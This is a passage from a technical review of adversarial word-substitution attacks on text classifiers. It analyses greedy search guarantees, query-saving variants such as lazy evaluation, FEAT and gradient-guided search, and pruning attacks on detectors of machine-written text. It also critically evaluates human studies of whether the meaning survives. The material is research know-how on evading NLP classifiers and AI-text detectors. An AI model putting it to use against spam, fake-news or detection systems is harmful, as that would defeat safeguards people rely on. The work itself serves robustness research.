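For a short text, a researcher can calculate γ exactly. With ten open positions and one candidate for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the text, including the original. The researcher queries them all, and f(S) for each set S is the highest score among the versions that change only positions in S. L and A can be chosen in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and calculating all the ratios needs no further queries. With three candidates per position, the number of queries rises to about a million, which is still feasible for a small classifier.

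Longer texts require sampling. The simplest test takes a set S and two further positions, i and j, and checks whether

f(S ∪ {i}) + f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) − f(S ∪ {i, j})

is negative. A negative value means that changing i makes j more valuable. A function is submodular if and only if this never happens. Each test needs four queries if the researcher fixes one candidate per position and applies every replacement in the set. Testing 1,000 such combinations on each of 100 texts would take 400,000 queries.

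A useful report would give the share of tests that fail and the size of the failures, in logits and as a fraction of the margin. Failures of 0.001 on a margin of 2 have little effect on greedy search, but one failure of 1.4, like that of "dull" and "terrible", can decide whether the attack succeeds. The report should also separate random sets S from the sets that greedy search reaches, because the greedy proof depends only on the latter. Bian and colleagues use those sets to define a "greedy submodularity ratio", which is never lower than the ordinary one.

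Sampling can reveal violations but can't rule them out. If 1,000 random tests find none, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such tests would fail. A text with 100 open positions has 4,950 pairs, so about 15 pairs could still work only together, and one such pair makes γ zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that sampling can also overstate γ, because the lowest ratio in a sample is never below the true minimum, so putting it into the greedy bound gives a guarantee that may not hold.

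Cleverer tests can't fully remove this problem. In *Submodularity Is Barely Testable*, Palit and Yoshida (2026) prove that any method that reliably distinguishes submodular functions from those far from submodular needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries for n positions. A function is far from submodular if at least some fixed, very small fraction of its values would have to change to make it submodular. The bound is about a million queries for 10,000 positions but only four for 100, so it doesn't rule out a quick test for a film review. An older result they cite, by Seshadhri and Vondrák, matters more at that length. It implies that some function of 100 positions fails fewer than one in four billion of the tests above, even though at least 1% of its values would have to change to make it submodular.

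Testing whether a function is close to submodular on average takes far fewer queries, and Palit and Yoshida cite methods for which the number doesn't depend on n. Their own hardest examples are extremely close to submodular by this measure. Such a test could show that large violations are not widespread, but it could miss a single harmful pair.

### The measurements so far

No published study appears to have measured γ for word replacements on a text classifier. Liu and colleagues came closest when they checked for exact submodularity, counting every text with a violation, however small.

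Methods that explain a classifier's decisions already collect some of the data needed to check whether returns diminish. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) describes CLOSS, Pope and Fern's 2021 method for finding a small set of word substitutions that changes the label. CLOSS scores each substitution by its Shapley value, the average gain from adding it to various sets of other substitutions. The average doesn't show whether the gains shrink or grow as the sets get larger, but anyone who kept the individual gains could compare them.

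Recent estimates of γ in other language tasks vary widely. *KITE* (2025) studies how to choose worked examples for a language model's prompt. It sampled sets of examples from several datasets and found minimum ratios mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, which would guarantee 50–59% of the best value. However, its objective is computed from text embeddings, not from a classifier's response to altered words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* scored nine sets of grading criteria by how much information the criteria provide together and found ratios of only 0.13–0.41, which would guarantee 12–34%. Neither study indicates which range a sentiment classifier would fall into.

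Greedy and beam search perform similarly in attacks on BERT, which is indirect evidence that greedy search seldom misses much. But beam search also builds on changes that help early on, so both can miss pairs of changes that help only when made together. Exact calculations on short texts would be more informative because they would include the pairs that neither search tries.

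## Reducing the number of queries

Full greedy search tests every remaining replacement before it makes each change. For W words with T candidates each and a budget of m changes, this takes T × (W + (W − 1) + … + (W − m + 1)) queries. A 100-word review with ten candidates per word and a budget of 20 takes 18,100 queries, or about half an hour at ten queries a second. If the budget is a fixed share of the text, the number of queries grows on the order of W²T, so a review twice as long takes about four times as many.

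Attackers have found several searches that need fewer queries. Some keep the guarantee of greedy search, while others give it up and rely on a ranking, a gradient or a trained network that tends to work.

### Reusing earlier measurements

Lazy evaluation, which Minoux published in 1978, skips most of the repeated tests. The search measures every gain once and stores the results from highest to lowest. Before each later change, it first remeasures only the top entry. If the new value is at least as high as every other stored value, the search makes that change. If not, it moves the entry down the list and remeasures the new top entry. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) used lazy evaluation to attack image classifiers.

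When the objective is submodular, the gain from a candidate change can't rise as the search makes more changes, so each stored value is an upper limit on the current gain. If a candidate stays at the top of the list after its gain is recomputed, no candidate below it can have a larger gain. Lazy evaluation therefore makes the same choices as full greedy search, apart from ties, and has the same guarantee.

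In the short review, the stored gains are 0.8 for "film", 0.7 for "plot" and 0.1 each for "dull" and "terrible". After choosing "film", the search measures "plot" again and gets 0.2. This is above 0.1, so it chooses "plot" without measuring the other two again. Choosing three changes this way takes six evaluations of f instead of nine.

In the worst case lazy evaluation saves no queries, but Moon and colleagues cite work on other problems where it was several orders of magnitude faster. A text attack with a small budget can't save that much. The first pass over the 100-word review takes 1,000 queries and each of the other 19 changes needs at least one more, so the minimum is 1,019, about an eighteenth of the number that greedy search needs without lazy evaluation.

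Lazy evaluation can miss the best change when one change increases the gain from another. Suppose the attacker has already softened "dull", and softening "terrible" would now gain 1.5, but its stored value is still 0.1. If changing "film" still gains 0.8, the search chooses "film" without measuring "terrible" again. Full greedy search would have measured "terrible" again and chosen it. The weaker guarantee based on the submodularity ratio γ doesn't apply here either, because its proof assumes that each step takes the position with the largest current gain.

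The unit of the target score also matters for lazy evaluation, but not for full greedy search. Lazy evaluation compares a new gain with gains measured earlier, when the score was lower. Suppose a text starts at a logit of −4 and change A, which adds 2, is chosen first. Change B adds 1 on its own but only 0.5 after A, and change C always adds 0.9.

| | Stored gain, logit | Gain after A, logit | Stored gain, probability | Gain after A, probability |
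|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.131 |

C is the better second change. With logits, B's new gain of 0.5 falls below C's stored 0.9, so the search measures C again and chooses it. With probabilities, B's new gain of 0.063 is above C's stored 0.025, so the search chooses B without measuring C again.

The same effect appears in the example Moon and colleagues use to show that their objective isn't submodular. They take a linear classifier with two pixels and measure the attack by minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Raising one pixel increases this measure by 0.57, and then raising the other increases it by 1.43. On the logit scale each pixel adds exactly 2, so the function is modular. An attacker who sees the probabilities from a two-label classifier can convert them to logits without extra queries.

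### Sampling positions

Stochastic greedy search evaluates a random sample of positions at each step and changes the best one. Moon and colleagues credit the method to a 2015 paper by Mirzasoleiman and others. With n positions and a budget of m changes, each sample contains (n/m) × ln(1/θ) positions, where θ is a small number that the attacker chooses. The whole search evaluates about n × ln(1/θ) positions, whatever the budget.

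A small change to the greedy proof makes it cover this method. Suppose j positions from the best set O are still unchanged. A sample of this size includes at least one of them with probability at least (1 − θ) × j/m. When it does, the search gains at least as much as it would from a random member of the j. On average, a step therefore closes at least (1 − θ)/m of the remaining gap, compared with 1/m for full greedy search. After m steps, the expected gain is at least 1 − e^(−(1 − θ)) of the best gain, or 59% for θ = 0.1.

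For the 100-word review, θ = 0.1 means sampling 12 positions at each step. With ten candidates for each position, 20 steps take 2,400 queries. Reducing θ to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 62.8%, the sample to 24 positions and the number of queries to 4,800.

If returns diminish only approximately, each step closes on average γ(1 − θ)/m of the gap, with γ taken over every set the search might reach. Stochastic greedy search therefore still has a guarantee in this case, while lazy evaluation does not. But the argument assumes that the only constraint is a limit on the number of positions. It does not extend to the one-half guarantee for pairs of position and replacement, because the proof of that guarantee compares each greedy choice with one particular pair from the best set, and a random sample will often leave that pair out.

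A sample that is too small gives almost no guarantee of finding a good change. The random-shortlist search in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* sampled only two, four, six or ten changes at each step. The health records allow 200 × 4,130 = 826,000 single changes, and for a budget of three and θ = 0.1 the formula requires a sample of about 634,000. With its much smaller samples, the search succeeded against only 10–25% of the standard model's predictions. On the intrusion records it succeeded about 90% of the time at every sample size, probably because so many single changes worked there that even a few random ones were likely to include a good one.

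### Scoring each word once

Word importance ranking measures each word's importance at the start and then keeps that order. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version. Its Greedy Attack, which despite its name is not the full greedy search described above, replaces one word at a time with a blank and records how likely the classifier is to change its label. It selects the k highest-scoring words, then goes through them in order, trying every replacement for each and keeping the best.

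This takes W + kT queries. The 100-word review needs 100 queries to rank the words and 200 to try ten replacements for each of 20 words. Even if the attacker tries replacements for every word, the total is W + WT, or 1,100.

| Search | Queries for the 100-word review | Greedy guarantee under submodularity |
|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 18,100 | yes |
| Lazy evaluation | 1,019 to 18,100 | yes |
| Stochastic greedy, θ = 0.1 | 2,400 | slightly weaker, on average, with one candidate per position |
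| Importance ranking | 300 | no |

The ranking doesn't account for overlap between the effects of different words. Suppose ten words all raise the same feature by 1, ten other words each raise a different feature by 0.9, and the budget is ten. The first ten words have the highest scores, so the attack changes all of them and gains 1 in total. Full greedy search changes one of them and then nine from the second group, because the other nine in the first group no longer add anything. It gains 9.1. The function is submodular, and if both groups grow with the budget, the ranking's share of the best gain falls towards zero. Skipping words whose replacements no longer help would fix this example, but not one in which each extra word from the first group still adds 0.01.

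The effect of blanking a word can also differ from the effect of replacing it. Blanking a word may change the score a lot even if no synonym does. And if either of two harsh words is enough to keep the review negative, blanking only one has little effect, so both can rank low.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on word-level classifiers, Greedy Attack lowered accuracy more than any other method. On film reviews, changing two words reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by 75%. The replacements came from the 500 most frequent words in the data and did not have to be synonyms. In one review, "limited range of emotions" became "limited range of worst". The result shows that a single ranking can find influential positions, but it is weak evidence about attacks restricted to synonyms.

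### Gradients for the positions, queries for the words

Lei and colleagues combine a gradient ranking with a search over several words at once. Each round of their gradient-guided greedy search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the target score with respect to each word's vector.
2. Select the five words whose gradients are longest.
3. Build every text that changes some or all of these five words, using any of their candidates.
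4. Query all of these texts and keep the one with the highest score.

The search repeats this, recomputing the gradients each time, until the target score passes 0.7 or it has changed the permitted share of the words. The first step requires white-box access.

The length of a gradient indicates how much the score could change if the word's vector shifted slightly in the most favourable direction. The available synonyms may lie in other directions, so a long gradient doesn't guarantee that any of them will help. Lei and colleagues use the gradient only to decide which words to try replacing. They choose the replacements by running the classifier, which avoids the inaccurate predictions that make purely gradient-based attacks weak.

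Testing combinations can also reveal changes that work only together. If "dull" and "terrible" are both among the five words, the search tries softening both and finds the joint gain of 1.6. But the list may not include both. In a network with max-pooling, a filter passes its gradient only to the window with the highest response, so if that filter responds to harsh words, only the harshest word receives its gradient.

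The number of queries in a round grows very quickly with the number of candidates per word. Lei and colleagues allow up to 15, which gives each word 16 options including the original. Five words then have 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations, and Bao and colleagues' formula for the method's queries gives the same number. The experiments must have tested far fewer texts, because the method ran several times faster than ordinary greedy search. Fifteen is only an upper limit, and the filters for meaning and fluency can remove many of the candidates. If three survived for each word, a round would need 4⁵ = 1,024 queries.

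To isolate the effect of the search method, Lei and colleagues ran three searches on a convolutional network with the same candidates and no sentence rewriting. The table shows success rates when up to 20% of the words could be changed. The times in brackets have no stated unit, so only their ratios are informative.

| Dataset | Greedy, one word at a time | Gradient only | Gradient-guided greedy |
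|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% (1.46) | 12.8% (0.21) | 45.4% (0.31) |
| Emails | 24.9% (0.33) | 3.4% (0.05) | 45.3% (0.09) |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% (0.21) | 9.1% (0.03) | 55.9% (0.05) |

The gradient-guided search took about a quarter of the time of ordinary greedy search and flipped more labels on every dataset. This is odd, because it examines only five words per round, while ordinary greedy search examines all of them. On the news articles, a larger budget also barely helped ordinary greedy search, whose success rate rose from 26.2% when it could change 5% of the words to 28.4% when it could change 20%.

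### Noise from dropout

Lei and colleagues attribute the result partly to dropout. They left 5% dropout on while attacking the network, so the same text could get a different score each time. They suggest that the effect of changing one word was too small to distinguish from this noise, whereas changing five at once had a clearer effect.

Suppose a useful replacement adds 0.03 to the score and noise typically shifts a score by 0.05. Five useful replacements together add 0.15, three times the typical noise. On a 100-word text with 15 candidates per word, ordinary greedy search compares 1,500 noisy scores at its first step. Even if all 1,500 replacements were useless, noise alone would typically make the best one appear to gain about 0.16, assuming the noise is normally distributed. The search would therefore often pick a useless replacement over a useful one. The gradient-guided search also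 keeps the highest of many noisy scores, but the real differences among its texts are larger.

Noise weakens the greedy guarantee by an amount that grows with the budget. If every measured score is within ε of the true one, the position that greedy search picks can be up to 2ε worse than the best available. Putting this into the earlier proof gives a guaranteed gain of

(1 − (1 − 1/m)^m) × (best gain − 2mε).

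With a budget of 20 and ε = 0.05, the last term is 2. If the best set would gain 4, the guarantee drops from 2.57 to 1.28. Dropout noise has no such strict limit, so in practice even this weaker guarantee would hold only with some probability. Averaging 100 runs of each text would cut the typical error to a tenth, but it would take 100 times as many queries. Lazy evaluation is especially vulnerable to noise, because if the first pass measures a good word's gain as too low, the word can fall so far down the list that the search never measures it again.

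Dropout may not fully explain the advantage of the gradient-guided search, which can also find pairs of changes that help only when made together. Ordinary greedy search misses these pairs even without noise. The printed algorithm also checks the limit on changed words only between rounds, so a final round can exceed it by up to five words. In a 100-word text with a 5% limit, that could double the number of changes. Running the searches again without dropout and with a strict limit would show how much of the advantage remains.

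### Shortlists for every combination

The greedy search in *Attackability Characterization* tests each new option with every subset of the earlier changes, so the number of queries per step doubles each time. With 22,040 possible replacements in an intrusion record, six steps need up to about 1.4 million queries (63 × 22,040).

Wang and colleagues reduce the number of queries with orthogonal matching pursuit-based greedy search (OMPGS). For each subset of the earlier changes, OMPGS computes the gradient at the altered record, shortlists the few changes with the largest gradient entries, and queries only those. With a shortlist of four, six steps take 63 × 4 = 252 queries and 63 gradient computations. The number of subsets still doubles at every step, so the method suits small budgets.

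OMPGS was the faster search in the earlier table for the three LSTMs. On the standard model, it flipped 98% of predictions on both datasets and averaged fewer than two changes per record. The method of Lei and colleagues, also with a shortlist of four, flipped 99–100% but averaged 3.2 changes on the intrusion records and 4.3 on the health records. Their method picks the highest-scoring combination of changes, even if a smaller one would flip the label.

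Wang and colleagues base their guarantee for OMPGS on a theorem that a large gradient ensures a minimum gain. The guarantee has the same flaw as their bound on γ, because it assumes that an attacker can partly replace a word. For the earlier score s + t − s² − t² + st, their formula gives a minimum gain of 1/6 from changing one word, but the actual gain is zero. The shortlist is therefore a heuristic, although it worked well in these tests.

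### Treating words as slot machines

Bao and colleagues avoid the doubling with a method called FEAT. It is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the others. FEAT treats each feature of the input (each word, in a text) as a machine. The reward for changing a feature depends on how far the highest score of any wrong label then exceeds the correct label's original score.

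FEAT uses gradients to shortlist some features and tests all the candidates for each. It then picks features one at a time by their average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for features it has seldom tried or whose rewards vary a lot. After a number of picks equal to about a third of the budget, it computes new gradients and makes a new shortlist. With ten shortlisted words, ten candidates each and a budget of 20, three rounds would take about 320 queries.

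Bao and colleagues tested FEAT on Yelp reviews with labels from one to five stars, allowing up to six changed words:

| Method | Access | Queries | Seconds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search that reconsiders earlier changes | black-box | 24,000 | 0.52 | 97% |
| FEAT with a random shortlist | black-box | 2,057 | 0.14 | 90% |
| TextFooler | black-box | 167 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | white-box | 10,000 | 0.15 | 78% |
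| OMPGS | white-box | 7,000 | 1.25 | 96% |
| FEAT | white-box | 887 | 0.14 | 97% |

FEAT matched the success rate of the greedy search with less than a twenty-seventh of the queries. It was only about four times faster, because a computer can process many queries together and FEAT also has to compute gradients. TextFooler, an attack that uses word importance ranking, needed even fewer queries, but it applies its own rules about which words may replace which, so the difference in success may come partly from those rules and not from the search. Any wrong label counted as a success, so changing a prediction from four stars to three was enough.

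On the intrusion records, with up to five changes, FEAT succeeded 92% of the time with 111 queries, while the greedy search succeeded 80% of the time with 37,000. On malware reports with 5,000 yes/no features, FEAT succeeded 91% of the time with 5,923 queries, and the greedy search 88% with 213,256. Every search had a limit of 1,000 seconds per input, which may have stopped the slowest ones before they found a flip.

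The paper also proves a limit on FEAT's regret, the total reward it loses by not always picking the best feature on its shortlist. This differs from the greedy guarantee, which compares the result with the best *set* of changes. The best single feature is a poor standard for an attack that has to combine several. The proof assumes that each feature's rewards keep the same distribution, although that distribution can shift as the text changes. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments suggesting that the shift is small within a round.

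Even under these assumptions, the limit is too loose to be useful for short attacks. With a budget of six, a round has two picks. Rewards lie between 0 and 2, so the regret can't exceed 4, but the formula gives at least 16 × ln 2, or about 11, for each shortlisted feature other than the best.

### Training a network to choose the changes

All of these methods run a new search for each text. Yang and colleagues' second method, Gumbel Attack, instead trains two neural networks on a collection of texts. One learns which positions to change and the other learns which words to put there. To attack a new text, the attacker runs both networks and makes the changes they rank highest, so the search needs no queries.

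A choice between words is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient for training. The Gumbel trick replaces the choice with a set of random weights that add up to 1. During training, the target classifier receives a weighted mixture of word vectors, and the gradient passes back through the mixture to the network that set the weights. As the attacker lowers a setting called the temperature, the mixture comes closer to a single word.

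This form of training needs the target classifier's gradients. In a black-box attack, the networks can instead learn from the scores that Greedy Attack would compute. This requires many queries in advance, but the later search requires none. Gumbel Attack was the fastest method in Yang and colleagues' comparison, even including training time, and this advantage grows with the number of texts.

Gumbel Attack was less effective, however. Changing two words in film reviews lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 25%, compared with 75% for Greedy Attack. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, Gumbel Attack also did worse than a method that uses gradients to pick both positions and words. But its changes to film reviews carried over better to other networks. When Yang and colleagues gave the altered reviews to a different classifier, Greedy Attack lost some of its effect, while Gumbel Attack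 had about the same success as before. There is no guarantee about how close the choices made by Gumbel Attack's two networks are to the best ones.

### Undoing changes

Unlike most of the searches described so far, Moon and colleagues' image attack can undo changes. It raises or lowers every pixel by a fixed amount, and the set function's input is the set of raised pixels. Raising a pixel can reduce the score, so the function isn't monotone and plain greedy search has no fixed guarantee. The attack therefore alternates between adding pixels to the set and removing them, continuing each step as long as it increases the score. Both steps use lazy evaluation.

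If the objective is submodular and non-negative, and this local search runs until no single addition or removal helps, either the set it finds or that set's complement has at least a third of the best possible value. The attacker checks both. Moon and colleagues extend the result to approximately submodular objectives by subtracting a penalty, which is the size of the worst violation of submodularity multiplied by a number that grows with the square of the number of items. For small images, they start with 192 blocks of pixels. If the set found and the best set each contain half of the blocks and share half of their members, the multiplier is 9,168. A violation of about 0.87, like the one in their own two-pixel example, would make the bound meaningless.

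The attack still fooled the classifier on 98.5% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with an average of 722 queries. The best earlier black-box method in the comparison managed 94.9% with 1,030. Some of the reduction in queries came from starting with large blocks and splitting them later, which works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects, a regularity that neighbouring words lack. But the attack also processes its blocks in groups of 64 and starts making changes before it has measured them all. A text attacker could do the same to avoid the many queries of the first pass, at the risk of using part of the budget on words that have little effect.

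For text, removing changes is most useful after the label has flipped. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this step, called pruning, in an attack on detectors of machine-written text. A separate model that the attacker controls ranks the words and suggests replacements. The attack makes these replacements in order, querying the detector after each, until the label flips. It then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each if the label stays flipped and putting the replacement back if it doesn't. Pruning takes one query per changed word and needs only the detector's label, not its score.

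The attack flipped 96.6% of the detector's correct labels with an average of 63 queries, compared with 72.3% and 691 for TextFooler. Most of the saving comes from the outside model, because the attack tries one suggested replacement per word instead of querying the detector about every candidate. That model's ranking was trained partly on the detector's outputs, so the attacker needs some access to the detector beforehand. Against a detector that Li and colleagues had trained to resist this attack, the success rate fell to 46.1% and the average rose to 191 queries.

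Pruning can correct some of greedy search's mistakes. In the earlier example with three words and five features, the margin was 3.5. Greedy search chose word 3 first and needed all three words to flip the label. Restoring word 3 leaves a gain of 4.0, so the label stays flipped with only words 1 and 2 changed, which is the smallest possible set. Pruning also works for the short review with its budget of three, but only if the attacker lets the search exceed the budget temporarily. With one extra word, greedy search changes all four words and flips the label. Restoring "plot" then leaves "film", "dull" and "terrible" changed, at +0.4.

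When restoring a word can never raise the target score, one pass of pruning is enough, because a word that the attacker couldn't restore earlier still can't be restored after other words have been. The attack then fails if any remaining change is undone, but a different, smaller set of changes may also succeed. In the earlier example with 30 features, the attacker has to raise every feature, so pruning can't restore any of the four words that greedy search changed, although changing two other words would have been enough.

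## Word and sentence rewriting, and whether the meaning survives

All of these searches assume the attacker already has a list of acceptable replacements. If the list contains words that change the meaning, a better search just finds more texts that a reader, like the model, would label differently from the original.

### Where the candidates come from

Some attackers take candidate replacements for a word from WordNet, a hand-built database of English that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. Others use word vectors, which place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and take the word's nearest neighbours as candidates. Antonyms also occur in similar contexts, so these attackers often use vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. A masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to guess missing words, can also suggest words that fit a given place, but they may not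 mean the same as the original.

Lei and colleagues take up to 15 neighbours of each word as possible replacements, using word vectors trained on pairs of paraphrases. They paraphrase sentences with a model trained on millions of machine-translated examples. To check that a replacement is similar in meaning to the original, they use word mover's distance, which measures how far the word vectors of one text would have to move to match those of another. They convert this distance to a similarity between 0 and 1 and require at least 0.75.

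A language model also filters word swaps by estimating how probable the text is. A swap may change the logarithm of that probability by at most 2, so it can make the text up to about seven times less probable. The team turned this filter off for emails, which contained so many corrupted words that the language model was ineffective.

The attack checks each word swap separately, so ten swaps that each lower the log-probability by 1.9 would all pass, even though together they could lower it by 19 and make the text more than a hundred million times less probable.

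### Sentences first, then words

The joint attack begins with a greedy search over sentence paraphrases, which stops when the score reaches 0.7 or the search has rewritten the permitted share of sentences. For a ten-sentence review with 15 paraphrases per sentence and a limit of 20% (two sentences), this takes at most 150 + 135 = 285 queries. If the score is still below 0.7, the attack then uses the gradient-guided greedy search described earlier to replace words.

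The sentence stage uses only the classifier's score because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words. A gradient has one vector for each word of the current text, in order. If "The plot is terrible" became "This film has a terrible plot", a gradient estimate would compare "plot" with "film" and "terrible" with "a", and have nothing to compare with the last two words. Every later word in the review would also move two places.

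Starting with sentences also prevents a paraphrase from undoing earlier word swaps. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order against a search system. It adds whole passages to a document, then replaces words with synonyms chosen using gradients. The attack only aims to raise the document's ranking, so the changes don't have to go unnoticed.

### How far accuracy fell

Lei and colleagues tested the joint attack on a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. The classifiers labelled news articles as fake or real, emails as spam or not, and Yelp reviews as one-star or five-star. The attack could replace 20% of the words. It could also rewrite 20% of the sentences in news articles and reviews, and 60% in emails.

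The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy under Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy attack, which changed one word at a time and could change 50% of the words but no sentences. The "reported" column gives figures from Kuleshov and colleagues' paper, and the "rerun" column gives results Lei and colleagues obtained with their own candidates.

| Classifier and data | Unaltered texts | Joint attack | Word-only, reported | Word-only, rerun |
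|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, news | 93.1% | 35.4% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| CNN, emails | 99.1% | 48.6% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| CNN, Yelp | 93.6% | 23.1% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| LSTM, news | 93.3% | 16.5% | 37.0% | 22.8% |
| LSTM, emails | 99.7% | 31.1% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 29.2% |

The joint attack lowered accuracy more than the word-only attack in five of the six cases. The word-only attack did better against the LSTM on Yelp reviews. Lei and colleagues conclude that rewriting sentences as well as words is much more effective than replacing words alone, but the two attacks also differ in how they search for words and how many they may change.

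The earlier word-only comparison on the CNN gives a better estimate, because it tested gradient-guided search alone with the same 20% limit on words. The accuracies in the table imply that the joint attack flipped about 62% of the labels on news, 51% on emails and 75% on Yelp, or about 17, 6 and 19 percentage points more than the word search alone. The gain was smallest on emails, even though the attack could rewrite three times as large a share of the sentences there.

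Sentence rewriting helped most when the attack could change few words. Against the LSTM on Yelp reviews, replacing 10% of the words succeeded about 5% of the time. The success rate rose to almost 60% when the attack first rewrote up to 60% of the sentences, though most of the review could then be new text.

Lei and colleagues also cite as an advantage that the joint attack replaces fewer words than the word-only attack, but their count leaves out the words inside rewritten sentences. If the attack rewrites 20% of the sentences completely and replaces another 20% of the words elsewhere, about 40% of the text is new. For emails the figure could reach 80%, above the 50% limit on the word-only attack.

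They say that sentence paraphrases preserve the meaning almost perfectly, but they don't test this separately. They also observe that a paraphrase that only adds or deletes a space sometimes changes the classifier's output a great deal. In those cases the meaning surely survives, but the change in output has more to do with how the program splits text into words than with the wording.

### Five readers and sixty texts

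To check the altered texts, Lei and colleagues showed five people 60 texts, half original and half altered. The readers labelled each text and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a person had written it. The team took the majority label and the average rating.

| Data | Correct labels, original | Correct labels, altered | Rating, original | Rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 50% | 3.06 | 3.13 |
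| Emails | 80% | 80% | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 1.93 | 2.10 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the altered texts are coherent and faithful to the originals, but their test is too small to show this. All the label percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten texts per entry. The readers would then have labelled all ten altered Yelp reviews correctly. Even if a quarter of all altered reviews had lost their original label, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time. The drop on news, from seven correct to five, is also uncertain, because a drop at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time if the changes had no effect.

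A majority vote also hides individual mistakes. If each of five readers independently mislabels a text 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. Someone reading a review online reads it alone, so their error rate would be the 30%.

The news articles are a poor test of meaning, since readers often can't tell whether a story is fake without outside facts. Readers gave real Yelp reviews only 1.93 out of 5 for seeming human, so a similar score for altered reviews is weak evidence that they look natural. Neither task had readers judge whether an altered text still meant the same as the original.

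Tests this small were normal at the time. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, list how many people took part in earlier studies: three for HotFlip, five for the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, 20 for the one by Alzantot and colleagues, and two for TextFooler.

### Checking the synonyms

Researchers can check the candidates without asking readers. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word swaps made in news articles by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from WordNet. PWWS ignores which sense of a word the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a fair replacement for "recommend", but WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", which belong to a different sense. Of the swaps, 20.2% matched the sense in the text and 75.4% came from another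 sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

This measure is sometimes too strict. WordNet lists "horrific" as a synonym of "terrible" only in the sense of causing fear, so using it in a complaint about a film's acting counts as a mismatch, although most readers would accept it. A program also guessed the sense of each original word, and some guesses may be wrong. Still, these errors would have to be very common to explain a figure of 75%.

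Word vectors produced even fewer synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.2 synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 in another sense and 1.6 other forms of the same word, while the other 27 were none of these. BERT suggested fewer synonyms still, and occasionally an antonym. Lei and colleagues used the same method, but with different vectors and at most 15 neighbours, so these figures don't apply directly to their candidates.

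An attacker can tolerate a bad list if the filters remove the bad words. Chiang and Lee tested the usual filters and found that they often don't:

- **Similarity between word vectors** separated right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones with a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was good at excluding antonyms, at 0.98.
- **Similarity between passages**, which compares the vectors that a network assigns to the original and altered passages, was about as high for antonyms as for synonyms. Even after the team had replaced ten words with random common ones, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Many attacks accept anything above about 0.85, and some accept less.
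- **An automatic grammar checker** found 0.97 errors per sentence after the team had deliberately broken an average of 4.37 verbs in each.

### Larger tests with readers

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Alzantot and colleagues had reported that readers in their own study found the altered texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity gives the wrong answer, because people may call two sentences similar just for differing in only a few words.

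In one example, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike" in a positive film review. The classifier then labelled the review negative, and many readers would agree with that label. This counts as a successful attack, although the classifier may have made no mistake.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's filters stricter. They used readers' judgements to set a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the vectors of swapped words and 0.98 between passages, and they added a grammar checker. Readers agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. But the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews.

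Strict thresholds also exclude some good synonyms, so some of the lost flips may have preserved the meaning. Some of the remaining flips were also flawed. Chiang and Lee found that strict similarity thresholds favour other forms of the same word, such as "compares" for "compare", and that the grammar checker misses many of the resulting errors. Even so, most of TextFooler's success on these datasets depended on lenient filters. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reported similar problems with other attacks, most of which fooled the classifier but produced unnatural language and often failed to preserve the original label.

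Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. No participant labelled both the original and the altered version of a text. They gave 88.8% of the originals the expected label, but only 71.9% of the altered texts. The result depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8% |
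| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy search | word vectors | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | word vectors | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% |

With two labels, 55.4% is little better than guessing. A masked language model filling the gap in "a ___ film" may well produce "good" where the writer had put "bad". The labels for the greedy attack that Lei and colleagues used as their baseline did not differ significantly from those of the originals. This is the best evidence so far that greedy search with word-vector candidates can preserve the label, even though few of the candidates are strict synonyms. For example, replacing "ride" with "motorbike" ruins a sentence but does not make it less positive.

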